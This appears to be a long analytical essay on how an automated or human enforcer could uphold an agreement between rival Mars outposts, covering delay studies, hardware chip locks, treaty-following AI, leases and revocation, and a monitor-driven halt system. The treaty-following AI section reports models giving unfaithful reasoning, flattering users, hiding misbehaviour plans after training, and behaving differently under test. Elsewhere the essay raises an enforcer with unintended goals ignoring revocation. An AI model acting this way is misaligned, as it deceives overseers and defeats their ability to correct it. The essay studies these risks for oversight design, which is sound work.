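A human enforcer on Mars would live for years among the people they policed, and their messages to Earth would take minutes to arrive. No crew has yet travelled far enough to experience such a delay, but Russian researchers have simulated it on the ground.

In the longest experiment, Mars-500, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow in 2010 and 2011. From day 54 to day 470, the organisers delayed the crew's messages as a flight to Mars would. For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014), Basner, Dinges and colleagues had the men fill in weekly questionnaires about mood, stress and conflicts, tested their reaction times and tracked their sleep with wrist sensors.

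In 444 weekly questionnaires, the six crewmen reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 with one another. But fewer than one in ten questionnaires recorded a conflict with mission control, and two of the men reported 85% of all the conflicts. The man who reported the most had also shown the least desire to make a good impression in an earlier test, so the others may have kept quiet about theirs.

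The Mars-500 crew had fewer conflicts with mission control in the second half of its simulated mission. But Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) report in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* that the crew also told mission control less about its needs and problems over time and made more decisions alone. This sometimes kept mission control from making useful recommendations. Mistrust grew during and after a simulated loss of all communication, as each side guessed what the other thought. The researchers call this "detachment" and warn that it may lead a crew to resist mission control's advice.

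The researchers looked for the same trend in SIRIUS-19, in which three women and three men spent 120 days in the same chambers in 2019. (A 17-day run with a crew of six in 2017 was too short to show a trend.) Messages took five minutes each way on days 11 to 108. The researchers sorted the crew's statements into categories such as problems and requests, used software to analyse faces and voices, and tested the crew for anxiety and cohesion. The crew sent 200 video messages in the first week but only 115 to 120 a week near the end, and mentioned problems and requests less often. As in Mars-500, contact rose briefly around a simulated landing.

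The crew could also telephone mission control without delay in the first and last ten days. It had 320 calls in the first period and 34 in the second. The delay cannot have caused that drop directly, because it was absent both times. The crew may have lost the habit of calling, or it may have learned its job. Supolkina and colleagues accept that better skills explain part of the decline. Neither experiment included a similar crew without delays, so nobody can separate the effect of delay from the effect of months of confinement.

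The studies do not report how often crews refused a direct order, and mission control's role was to help crews rather than police them. The most useful warning for enforcement is that a delegate may gradually report less without ever deciding to disobey. Basner and colleagues suggest that more independence might reduce a crew's conflicts with mission control, but giving an enforcer more independence would also mean less oversight.

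### Kohler's three months

Kevin Kohler estimates that empires could cope with message times of about three months. Messages reach Mars much faster than that, but the estimate doesn't settle whether Earth could govern Mars. Forethought repeats the estimate, with the nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia as an example, but adds that it is unclear how quickly a government's control weakens as the delay grows. The empires behind the estimate also differed in many ways besides the speed of their messages.

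In Anderson's cases, a reply took at least two months between St Petersburg and Central Asia, about four between London and Burma in 1852, and at least five between St Petersburg and the Amur region in 1850. One-way times were therefore roughly one to two and a half months, all within Kohler's limit. Each empire held together, but each time someone on the frontier seized territory or started a war without orders, which Kohler's limit does not account for.

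An empire may lose a province once delays exceed roughly three months, but its officers disobeyed at much shorter delays. They remained loyal to the empire, and several wanted its medals. A's outpost could likewise stay loyal to its home state and still drill in B's safety zone, perhaps expecting thanks.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

An automated enforcer would avoid some of these problems. It would have no career to advance, and living with A's crew for years would not make it fond of them. Its designers could run the same program through thousands of simulated disputes before launch, whereas the czar could judge Kaufman only by his record and his word. If it obeyed an order to stand down, it could stop within minutes of receiving it, while Cherniaev took months to come home.

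But a machine would still be an agent, and the commission would depend on the machine's sensors for much of what it knew about Mars. An AI system might also have learned goals that its designers never intended, yet behave well in every simulated dispute. Vague rules would give it as much discretion as they gave Cherniaev. Like him, it could create a fait accompli. If it wrongly cut the power to A's mine for a month, B might defend the result as stubbornly as Russia's ministers defended the capture of Tashkent.

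A human enforcer is more likely than an automated one to notice that a rule no longer fits the facts, as when cutting the drill's power would endanger a sheltering crew. But a person who controls everyone's air could become a tyrant, and *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* predicts that authoritarian rule will be the norm in space settlements. The commission could give either kind of enforcer authority that expires at a set time unless Earth renews it.

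The choice between a human and a machine enforcer can differ from rule to rule. A human inspector has weeks to deal with illegal mining and can consult Earth by radio. Anderson's telegraph result suggests that such contact helps to keep delegates obedient. An uninspected launch takes hours, which is long enough for a person on Mars to lock the fuel pumps. Sabotage of an air supply may be over in ten minutes, while the inspector is asleep or an hour's drive away. The case for a machine is strongest for violations like this, because even a trusted person on Mars would be too late to stop them.

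## How an automated enforcer would detect a breach and act on it

An automated enforcer on Mars would have to carry out every step of the enforcement loop without help from Earth, except for the final review. Its sensors would take readings, and a program would compare them with the ruleset, a version of the agreement that a machine can check and apply. If the program found a breach, it would operate a switch, a valve or a lock. Engineers have used sensors and valves in space for decades, so the difficult part is comparing the readings with the ruleset.

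### What spacecraft already do alone

NASA's DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres across, on 26 September 2022 to test whether a collision could change an asteroid's path. Dimorphos was about 11 million km from Earth, so sending a picture to Earth and getting a command back would have taken about 73 seconds. DART travelled roughly 450 km in that time, so it steered itself for the last four hours. Its software found the target in camera images, predicted how far the spacecraft would miss by, and fired thrusters to correct its course.

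The Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance also navigate by camera, at a much lower speed. Wang's examples closer to Earth are Falcon 9 boosters, which guide themselves to a landing, and large satellite constellations such as Starlink, which increasingly rely on automated systems to avoid collisions.

Each of these machines steers towards or away from a physical object. If it drifts off course, the error is a distance, which the next picture helps it correct. A mining crew, unlike an asteroid, can disguise itself or argue that it had permission to be there. NASA could check whether DART had worked because telescopes showed that Dimorphos's orbital period had shortened by about half an hour. A and B, the two rival outposts on Mars, might never agree on whether a breach took place, so the enforcer's designers would have fewer agreed answers to test it against.

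### What the machine observes and what it controls

Suppose the enforcer has to watch A's drill. Ground sensors pick up vibrations, a beacon on the drill transmits its position, a meter records the power it draws, and a satellite photographs the site when it passes over. A could fake any one of these readings, for instance by removing the beacon and leaving it behind when the drill moves. Faking them all so that they still match would be much harder. Even accurate readings can be ambiguous, since a power draw of 40 kilowatts could come from a drill or a heater.

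Once the enforcer has found a breach, it can withhold something that A needs or it can use force.

| What the enforcer withholds | What it controls | How A could get round it | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A switch on the drill's supply | Use another generator | Cut the heat to a cabin on the same supply |
| Propellant | A valve on the fuel line | Fill the rocket from a private tank | Ground a rescue flight |
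| Computing | Locks on the chips that run A's robots | Use chips that have no locks | Stop robots that maintain the air supply |
| Launch clearance | A code that the engine controller needs | Replace the controller | Make an honest launch miss its window |

Withholding works only where A depends on something the enforcer controls, so A has to accept the locks in advance. Force, such as ramming the drill or cutting its cable, also works on equipment without locks. But a robot that can wreck A's drill can wreck B's too, and both crews would have to live beside it. Force is also harder to undo after a false alarm, because restoring power takes seconds while replacing a drill from Earth could take three years. Two rivals are therefore more likely to accept an enforcer that withholds than one that uses force.

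### Two rules written for a machine

A and B have agreed not to mine in each other's safety zones. Let *R* be the radius of B's zone, *r* the measured distance from A's drill to the centre of B's outpost, and *e* the largest possible error in that measurement. The machine's rule could be:

cut the drill's power if *r* + *e* < *R* and the drill motor is running.

With a radius of 5 km and an error of 50 metres, the enforcer acts only when *r* is below 4,950 metres, where the drill must be inside the zone. When *r* is between 4,950 and 5,050 metres, the drill could be on either side of the line. The two states can deal with this by leaving a strip of ground unused. Other leaks are harder to close:

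- A can park the drill outside the zone and bore at a slant, so that the bit crosses the line and the motor does not.
- A can melt ice near the boundary and pump out the water, which also drains ice from B's side without any drilling there.
- If B's crew asks A to dig out a buried colleague, the enforcer cuts the power to the rescue.

The other rule covers launches. Let *M* be the mass above which a vehicle needs inspection, *m* the measured mass of the loaded vehicle and *u* the largest error in weighing it:

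open the fuel valve only if *m* + *u* ≤ *M*, or if B has signed an inspection certificate for this vehicle and the inspector's seals are intact.

A could add cargo after the weighing, or launch several small vehicles and join them in orbit. A limit on the total mass launched in 30 days would prevent the second, but it would also delay ordinary freight. B could cheat too, by never sending an inspector and so grounding A's large rockets. If the states add that an inspection counts as passed after ten days without a visit, A can launch uninspected whenever illness keeps B's inspectors away that long.

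Mass is also only a proxy for the danger B fears. A light rocket could puncture a pressurised building, and most heavy ones would carry nothing more dangerous than machinery.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "no drilling within 5 km", settles most of the question in advance, while a standard leaves someone to judge each case when it comes up. The Outer Space Treaty uses a standard when it requires a state to consult others before an activity that it believes could cause "potentially harmful interference" with their activities, a phrase the treaty doesn't define.

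Suppose a rocket landing at A's outpost throws grit onto B's solar panels. Whether this is harmful interference might depend on how much power B lost, whether A had a safer landing site and whether B had left its panels unprotected. A bright-line rule against landing within 2 km would be easy to check, but it would forbid a harmless landing behind a hill and allow a damaging one at 2.1 km.

A standard can cover tricks that the treaty's drafters didn't foresee, such as pumping out B's ice. But the enforcer then has to weigh facts and excuses, and the loser can always say that it weighed them wrongly. With a rule, A can work out beforehand what the enforcer will do, which makes it easier both to comply and to find loopholes.

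### FlexHEG, a lock for AI chips

The most developed design for enforcing an agreement between states locally is for AI chips. States might limit dangerous AI development if they could be sure their rivals were doing the same, but inspections could expose secrets, and rival states rarely trust the same inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes building the trusted third party into the hardware, as a device called a flexHEG.

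Its first part is the guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version called an interlock, which all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. The guarantee processor can then monitor the chip's work without relying on the chip's own reports.

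Suppose two states agree to limit the computation used to train any one AI system. Training uses many chips at once, so each guarantee processor counts the arithmetic on its own chip and attaches a signed "receipt" to the result it passes on. The next processor adds its own count. The devices can then certify that the final total was below the limit without revealing the exact figure. They can also enforce the limit by blocking any step that would exceed it.

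The second part is an enclosure around both chips. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that someone has opened it, and a tamper-responsive one, which disables the chip. The wall of a tamper-responsive enclosure contains a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. The device then erases its secret keys, and it can also ruin the chip with a surge of voltage or a small charge of burning metal powder. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Tamper evidence is enough if the states only want to know what a chip has done, but enforcing a promise about what it will do requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because otherwise the owner could break the lock and keep using the chip.

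No enclosure is certain to hold. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break even the best.

The third part is the ruleset. The owner could control it alone, or every change could require signatures from several states. Each version could expire after, say, three months. A chip whose ruleset has expired either stops or falls back on a "baseline ruleset", a short list of uses that nobody can take away. Petrie and colleagues compare this list to a bill of rights.

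### Reporting or blocking

States could use these devices only to report violations, leaving any punishment to governments. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this a verification-based agreement and compare it with a ruleset-based one, in which the chips themselves block forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also covers detecting violations but not enforcement.

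The main advantage of blocking is that no state can quit the agreement overnight, since none can rewrite the ruleset alone. Blocking can also stop actors that punishment does not deter, such as terrorists or very powerful states. The danger is that state A secretly learns to break its locks while state B's still hold, and B may need a long time to catch up. Under a verification-based agreement, B could stop restraining itself as soon as it caught A cheating, so Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable in most cases.

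They support this with a simple model of two blocs racing to develop AI. Both blocs keep to an agreement if cheating first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth only about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at those values is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as cooperating. These figures are close to break-even, so a slightly larger prize would make cheating attractive.

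Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a brief breach could be decisive before anyone could respond, in which blocking is more stable. They doubt that AI development is such a case at present, because the decisive action would have to take only hours. On Mars, an uninspected launch or an attack on B's air supply would be over within hours, so a device that only reported the breach would mostly help to establish blame.

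### What a chip cannot check

David Dalrymple, who came up with the original idea for flexHEG, imagined a device that would apply an agreed ruleset entirely by itself, with no bugs, no way to break in and no need to send any information to an authority. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this is probably not feasible, at least for early versions.

A ban on dangerous computing would be hard to enforce locally, partly because a chip can't detect the purpose of a computation. A program that searches for security holes performs the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair the holes or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie add that a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, and even more difficulty detecting whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Local enforcement would require a program that could classify any possible computation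 as dangerous or safe. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could block a few clearly defined activities and that states could verify the rest by sharing test results.

The original idea would also need almost flawless locks. Petrie and colleagues think nobody could justify that much trust in a new technology, so inspectors would still have to visit, and they would need a register of who owns each device and where it is. A state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement gradually by making some without locks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that existing chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none. Petrie and Aarne estimate that locked chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unlocked ones in the most advanced AI work, counting from when a manufacturer starts designing them.

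### From chips to mines and launch pads

Several parts of the design would work on Mars, including its method for switching something off from a distance. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner can block a "stop" signal, so the only reliable method is a licence that runs out unless the authority renews it. A's drill could likewise be designed to run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. Permission from Earth would have to last at least two weeks to cover a solar conjunction, whereas a local enforcer could renew it every hour.

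An enforcer could also use the method for checking where a chip is, in which a trusted landmark sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 33 microseconds proves that the device is within 5 km. The test cannot prove that a device is far away, because the device can wait before replying. A's drill could therefore be inside B's zone and seem to be outside it by delaying its answer. The two states could prevent this by reversing the mining rule, so that A's drill has power only while it proves that it is close to a landmark on A's own ground. A slow answer would then harm only A. However, the answering device would have to be inseparable from the drill, and Petrie and colleagues consider a similar problem, keeping a chip fixed inside a military drone, very difficult.

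The baseline ruleset may be even more useful on Mars than on Earth, because it could keep air, heat and emergency radio running no matter what the enforcer decided. A Mars enforcer can't copy the tamper response exactly, because a lock that destroys itself when someone opens it is acceptable on an AI chip but could kill people if it controlled an air pump.

The largest difference from a flexHEG is where the evidence comes from. A flexHEG measures things that happen inside its enclosure, such as the number of calculations, while sensors at a mine or a launch pad measure things outside it. A could leave the lock on its fuel valve untouched and prop up the rocket so that the scale reads low. The enclosure would still protect the calculation, but the calculation would use a false reading.

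A small outpost also has advantages. It would at first import nearly all its complicated equipment, so the two states could fit the locks on Earth and inspect each other's work before launch, though this advantage would fade once A could build its own pumps and controllers. For chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in every thousand, which would catch a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices 63% of the time. Mars would need far fewer locks, so the states could take apart a larger share. If they built 20 and took apart 10 at random, they would find at least one of four sabotaged locks about 96% of the time, but a single sabotaged lock only half the time.

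Petrie and colleagues also describe a trick much like A's use of small rockets. A developer could split a large AI system into separate networks, each below the size limit, and combine them later. They expect the split system to perform worse, and suggest that developers report what they are training so that a regulator can notice many similar projects at once. A human reviewer on Earth could look for the same pattern in A's launch records. The enforcer would still have to allow each rocket, because each one obeys the rule.

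### Machines that would interpret the treaty

An AI system that understood the purpose of an agreement might avoid many of these leaks. Lawyers and computer scientists have begun to study AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) that obey both the law and their owners. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines a law-following AI as one that refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent would follow a state's instructions unless they would break a particular treaty.

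Suppose A tells its mining agent to melt ice just outside B's safety zone. Under the procedure that Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch, the agent would reason in writing before it acted:

1. It looks for anything in the goal or the plan that might conflict with the treaty, and notices that water may drain from B's side.
2. It finds the clause on mining and works out the plausible readings. "Mining" might mean only digging, or any removal of material.
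3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty names, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could set.
5. It goes ahead if the risk is low enough. Otherwise it refuses, and may suggest another site.

This agent polices only itself, which gives it an advantage over a flexHEG. It knows what A told it to do and why, unless A has lied to it. An enforcer using the same procedure to judge A's conduct from outside would have to guess A's purpose from vibrations and photographs.

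AI systems have done fairly well on legal tests. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that anonymous AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, scored from average to near-perfect. The judges praised the arguments' organisation but found their legal analysis weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which language models judged carelessness much as human jurors do, giving more weight to whether a precaution is common than to its cost. This is some evidence that AI can apply a standard such as reasonable care. But there is no body of past cases about grit on Martian solar panels, so a model or a juror would have little evidence of which precautions are common there.

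*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that treaty-following AI assumes a system that can "reflect" on legal questions and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss much of the evidence for this doubt themselves. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law, then gave plausible answers without using that method. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so A's agent might adopt a strained reading, or assume unlikely facts, that favoured A. When researchers trained models not to write down plans to misbehave, some learned to omit the plans and misbehave anyway.

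Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the parties may not need to know how an agent reasons. They could test it on many cases until both accepted its answers, much as people judge a court by its record. This is a good answer for routine disputes, but a weaker one if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, as some models have done, or if the first serious dispute on Mars is unlike any of the test cases. Newer models will probably make fewer obvious errors, but their greater skill could also make a dishonest argument harder to catch.

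O'Keefe and colleagues note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that designers would have to choose whether an AI follows the words of a law or its purpose. An agent that followed the words would let A pump out B's ice, while one that followed the purpose would forbid it. If two states each supplied their own agent, the agents could apply the same clause in opposite ways.

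A and B could avoid some of this by matching the kind of rule to the speed of the breach. For mining, the treaty can use a standard such as "harmful interference", and the enforcer can send its evidence to the commission on Earth for judgement. The clauses on launches and air supplies need conditions simple enough for a lock to check, even though those conditions will sometimes give the wrong result.

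## Keeping a distant enforcer answerable

An automated enforcer will make mistakes, whether it applies simple rules or interprets a treaty. The commission on Earth therefore needs a way to change the enforcer's rules and take away its authority. It can do this only by sending messages, which take minutes to reach Mars and may not get through for weeks during a solar conjunction.

### Acting on old instructions

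The same difficulty arises when several computers keep copies of the same data. A cash machine that loses its link to the bank can refuse to pay out, or it can rely on the last balance it received and risk overdrawing the account. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer generalised this choice in what became the CAP theorem, which states that a system can have only two of three properties: consistency (the computers agree on the data), availability (they respond to requests) and partition tolerance (the system keeps working when a failure splits the network into parts that cannot communicate).

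Gilbert and Lynch proved versions of the CAP theorem in 2002, and their *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* discusses what the trade-off between consistency and availability means in practice. Brewer pointed out in 2012 that designers can choose which of the two a system gives up when a link fails, but not whether links fail.

During an outage, an enforcer on Mars can either stop enforcing until the link returns or act on its last instructions, which the commission may have changed since. Suppose the commission gives A permission to drill in B's safety zone to reach a buried colleague, and the message doesn't get through. An enforcer that keeps enforcing will cut the power to the rescue, while one that stops will allow the rescue but also any illegal mining.

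For most of the year the link to Mars is slow rather than cut. Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, cover both cases by treating a cut link as an extremely slow one. A simplified version of their result applies to the enforcer. If it waits for a time *w* before it answers a question, and the newest instructions it can use left Earth a time *s* before the question arose, then

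*w* + *s* ≥ *d*,

where *d* is the one-way delay. With a delay of 20 minutes and an air leak that leaves two minutes to respond, the newest usable instructions left Earth 18 minutes before the leak began. During a conjunction they could be two weeks old.

Lee and colleagues also wrote software for each side of the trade-off. Centralized coordination keeps the disagreement between computers below a chosen limit, but users may wait forever if the link is cut. Decentralized coordination gives users an answer within a chosen time, but the disagreement can grow without limit.

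In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) doubts that the theorem helps much with practical systems and proposes asking how sensitive each operation is to network delay. On Mars, this would mean sorting the enforcer's tasks by how long they can wait. The enforcer would have to respond to an air leak without waiting for Earth, but it could wait before ruling on mining.

### How long a lease should last

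A lease is a grant of authority that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. It is a compromise between the two choices in the CAP theorem, because the enforcer may act on old instructions, but only until they reach a certain age. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for existing AI chips, whose built-in software could require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Auditors could withhold authorization until they had evidence that the chips' owner was following the rules.

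For the enforcer on Mars, a lease could work like this:

1. The enforcer sends its records to Earth every day.
2. The commission checks them. If it is satisfied, it signs a renewal that states when the lease will now end.
3. The renewal reaches Mars after one one-way delay, and the enforcer's lease runs until the new date.
4. If that date passes without another renewal, the enforcer loses its authority.

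The lease has to outlast the longest gap between renewals. Suppose the commission sends a renewal once a day, and a 14-day outage begins just before the next one is due. The last renewal is already a day old. The commission sends another as soon as the link returns, and this takes up to 22.3 minutes to arrive. To avoid an accidental lapse, therefore,

lease length ≥ longest outage + renewal interval + one-way delay.

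In this example, the lease must last at least 15 days and 22 minutes. To allow for one lost message, the commission should add another day.

However, two weeks may not be long enough to cover the outage. NASA planned for 18 days without contact during the 2025–26 conjunction, so a 16-day lease would have run out before contact resumed.

It also matters whether a lease runs from the signing of a renewal or from its arrival. If it ran for 16 days from arrival, someone who controlled a relay satellite could store renewals and release them one at a time, keeping the enforcer in power long after the commission stopped signing. Starting the lease at signing limits this, because a renewal held back for ten days has only six days left when it arrives.

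A relay satellite that sends messages around the Sun would allow much shorter leases. This table uses McBrayer and colleagues' estimate of about 27 minutes for the delay on that route. The renewal intervals are invented.

| Link to Mars | Longest outage | Renewal interval | One-way delay | Shortest safe lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, two-week conjunction | 14 days | 1 day | 22 minutes | 15 days 22 minutes |
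| Direct, as in 2025–26 | 18 days | 1 day | 22 minutes | 19 days 22 minutes |
| Relay, with one orbiter at Mars | 17 hours | 6 hours | 27 minutes | 23 hours 27 minutes |
| Relay, with constant coverage at Mars | none | 1 hour | 27 minutes | 1 hour 27 minutes |

A landing site would spend 17 hours out of view of a crewed ship in the orbit that NASA studied. A relay orbiting the Sun would not close that gap, so the two states would also need more satellites at Mars or a ground antenna.

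Very short leases make the enforcer depend on the relay. With a 90-minute lease, a two-hour relay fault would end the enforcer's authority. The commission could compromise by issuing one-day leases in normal months and a 20-day lease just before each conjunction, since astronomers can predict conjunctions decades ahead. If the commission relied on the relay instead, and the relay failed while Mars was behind the Sun, it could not send a longer lease.

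### Withdrawing authority early

Revocation means withdrawing an enforcer's authority before its lease ends. If the order gets through, it takes effect after the one-way signal delay of 3 to 22 minutes. If an outage or a jammer blocks it, the commission can only stop sending renewals and wait for the lease to expire. The enforcer may keep its authority until then, which could be up to the full length of the lease.

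A 20-day lease lasts through a conjunction, but it also lets a faulty enforcer keep cutting off the wrong drill for up to 20 days. This is the main drawback of a long lease. The risk is greatest during the conjunction, when the commission has no safe way to send a revocation.

The commission could reduce this risk by granting fewer powers for those weeks. The enforcer needs to be able to lock a fuel valve, because an illegal launch takes only hours. It has less need to cut power to a mine, because the commission could still stop illegal mining in time after the conjunction.

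A revocation is also useless if the faulty enforcer ignores it. A safer design stores the lease in the switches and valves, which accept the enforcer's commands only while the lease is valid. A malfunctioning enforcer then cannot extend its own authority unless it can tamper with the switches or valves.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI already uses a similar arrangement on Earth. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that a central halt order stops a job's output within 35 seconds. Its *Control Room* describes the underlying system, which covers the company's research work, including training, testing and data processing.

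A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, if it finds a serious problem, sends the training job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not, whether or not the model cooperates.

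The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores permissions temporarily so the software doesn't have to check with Control Room on every request. A stored permission is in effect a very short lease. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay further, aiming to stop jobs instantly.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until the service returns. In CAP theorem terms, OpenAI has given up availability, which is acceptable because delaying a research job for an afternoon does little harm.

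A copy of this system on Mars could stop an AI enforcer within 35 seconds of receiving an order. With Mars at its farthest, an order sent from Earth would take just under 23 minutes to stop the enforcer, nearly all of it signal travel. But if the permissions stayed on Earth, each new check would take up to 44.6 minutes for the round trip, and the enforcer would shut down at every conjunction. The switches on Mars would therefore have to store permissions for days or weeks, as the lease formula requires. OpenAI also owns the computers it wants to stop, whereas A might have both the opportunity and a reason to interfere with a switch at its own mine.

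### What happens when a lease lapses

When the enforcer loses its authority, equipment that doesn't need its permission keeps running, so the rules go unenforced and A can drill where it likes. Equipment that needs fresh permission from the enforcer locks, which stops the drill but also stops a rocket that could carry an injured crew member to a hospital.

The choice of default also affects who gains from jamming the link. If a lapse frees A's drill, A could block the renewals for two or three weeks and then start mining, whereas if a lapse locks the drill, B could block them to stop A from mining. The two states could make jamming less attractive by having a lapse lock both sides' mines, though this would still favour whichever side had more ice in storage.

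Locking is unacceptable for life support, because a crew cannot wait for a message before it breathes. Each kind of equipment therefore needs its own default:

| Equipment | When the lease lapses | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Air, heat and emergency radio | Keep running | A may divert some of the power to its drill |
| Drills | Stop after a day's warning | A crew may need one for a rescue |
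| Large rockets | Stay locked unless both commanders open them together | One commander may refuse |
| The enforcer's sensors | Keep recording | Nobody acts on a breach until the link returns |

The sensors should keep recording because punishment can still deter A even if it comes months later, and the commission will need evidence. B's own emergency valves, which seal off a leaking room, should not depend on a lease because they protect B's crew without restricting anyone else.

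Aarne and Petrie want flexHEG, the proposed lock for AI chips, to have a guaranteed minimum too, which would allow any computation on a small enough scale. They expect this to be very hard technically in early versions, though engineers might add it later. On Mars, this minimum could be power for a short list of air pumps and heaters. But the two states would have to wire these separately from the mine, or cutting power to the drill would shut them off too.

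### Who signs a change to the rules

The two states will want to correct their ruleset as they discover loopholes. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic procedure for flexHEG in which each device accepts a new ruleset only if all members of a small group of "approvers" have signed it. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Manufacturers would build the approvers' public keys into each device so that it could check their signatures but not produce them. Rulesets might expire after only a month while the technology was new and likely to contain bugs.

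Requiring every approver to sign a change prevents a majority from turning the rules against another approver. It also makes changes slow, and no rule can be stricter than the least cautious approver will accept. If five states each had an independent 90% chance of accepting an update, all five would accept it 59% of the time, while at least four would accept it 92% of the time.

Aarne and Petrie consider majority voting as an alternative. If an update needs *k* out of *n* votes, a state with more than *n* − *k* votes can still block it. If a state has fewer, the others could vote to slow down a type of chip that only it uses. On Mars, they might ban large nuclear reactors when only A had one. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto.

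A veto can cause a deadlock. If the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset before the old one expires, every device locks, and any approver can threaten to let this happen to win concessions. The threat is most dangerous from a state that has secretly learned to bypass its own locks, because its refusal to sign would disable only its rivals' devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the current ruleset without changing it.

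A majority of two states is both of them, so this doesn't help A and B. If one signature could extend the rules, whichever side preferred the old rules could keep them forever. A neutral third approver could break the tie. All three would have to sign a change, but any two could sign an extension. If A refused to cooperate, B and the neutral party could at least keep the rules that A had already accepted.

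But an extension cannot close a loophole. If A is draining B's ice by pumping out meltwater, A can veto an amendment that would stop this and keep pumping under the old rules. The states could avoid this by starting with strict rules and relaxing them only by agreement, which Aarne and Petrie call a "ratchet". A and B might begin by banning all extraction in a wide strip along the boundary, then permit particular methods once both had studied them. A veto would then preserve the ban. But if a permitted method later proved harmful, the states could not ban it again.

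The same question arises for renewals of the enforcer's lease. If both states have to sign each renewal, either can end enforcement within one lease length by refusing. If one signature is enough, the enforcer keeps working until both refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest something like this for chip licences, which would need a signature from only one of several major states, so a device could be disabled only if all of them refused. A one-signature rule would protect A's heaters from a hostile B, but it would be a poor way to license A's drill, because A would always sign for itself.

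Approvers can also cheat when they sign. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that agrees to a stricter ruleset and then secretly signs an extension of the old one for some of its own devices. They suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having devices report which version they are running, and having the device that holds each state's signing key assign a number to everything it signs. A state might still claim that some of its chips cannot report because they were lost in transit. A small outpost with 20 locks would find this excuse harder to use than a country with thousands of chips.

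A state can also gain by updating late. If its rival installs new restrictions on Monday and it waits until Friday, only the rival is bound for those four days. A and B could prevent this by giving each ruleset a fixed starting time, much as the armistice of 1783 fixed a date for each sea. The commission would need to send the update ahead of the starting time by at least the longest outage plus the one-way delay. Any lock that had not received it by the starting time would fall back on its defaults.

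### Forged, late and missing messages

Digital signatures make it very hard to forge an order without stealing a secret key, but they do not prevent someone from recording a genuine order and sending it again later. If the commission once cut the power to A's drill, B could replay that order whenever it wanted the drill to stop. Each message therefore needs a number, and the switch must reject any message numbered no higher than the last one it accepted. Petrie and Aarne describe the same protection for chips, which can block the installation of software older than the version recorded in secure memory.

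A lease also depends on the clock that measures it. Someone who can set the clock back can extend the lease past its expiry, so the clock has to be inside the same protective enclosure as the lock. Ordinary drift hardly matters, since a quartz clock might drift by less than a minute in 15 days.

Missing messages can mislead an enforcer even if every message it receives is genuine. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Sally posts on an online bulletin board that her son is missing, then that he has been found, and Joe replies that this is good news. A reader who receives Joe's reply before Sally's second post will think Joe is glad that the boy is missing. Timestamps show the order of the messages but not whether one is missing.

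On Mars, an enforcer might receive B's complaint that A is drilling in B's zone before it receives the commission's message permitting the drilling. If each message listed the earlier ones it relied on, the enforcer would know that something was missing and could wait. Waiting is reasonable for a mine but dangerous for an air leak. Some orders can be carried out in any sequence, such as withdrawing permission for a drill and for a rocket, but sequence matters for "cut the power" and "restore the power" because the later order determines whether the power is on.

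Messages to Mars would probably pass through a delay-tolerant network, in which each relay stores a message until it can reach the next one. Securing an internet connection usually requires the two computers to exchange messages first. With Mars at its farthest, a single exchange would take 44.6 minutes, and during an outage it would be impossible. Each message therefore has to carry its own proof of who sent it, and the receiver needs the sender's public key in advance.

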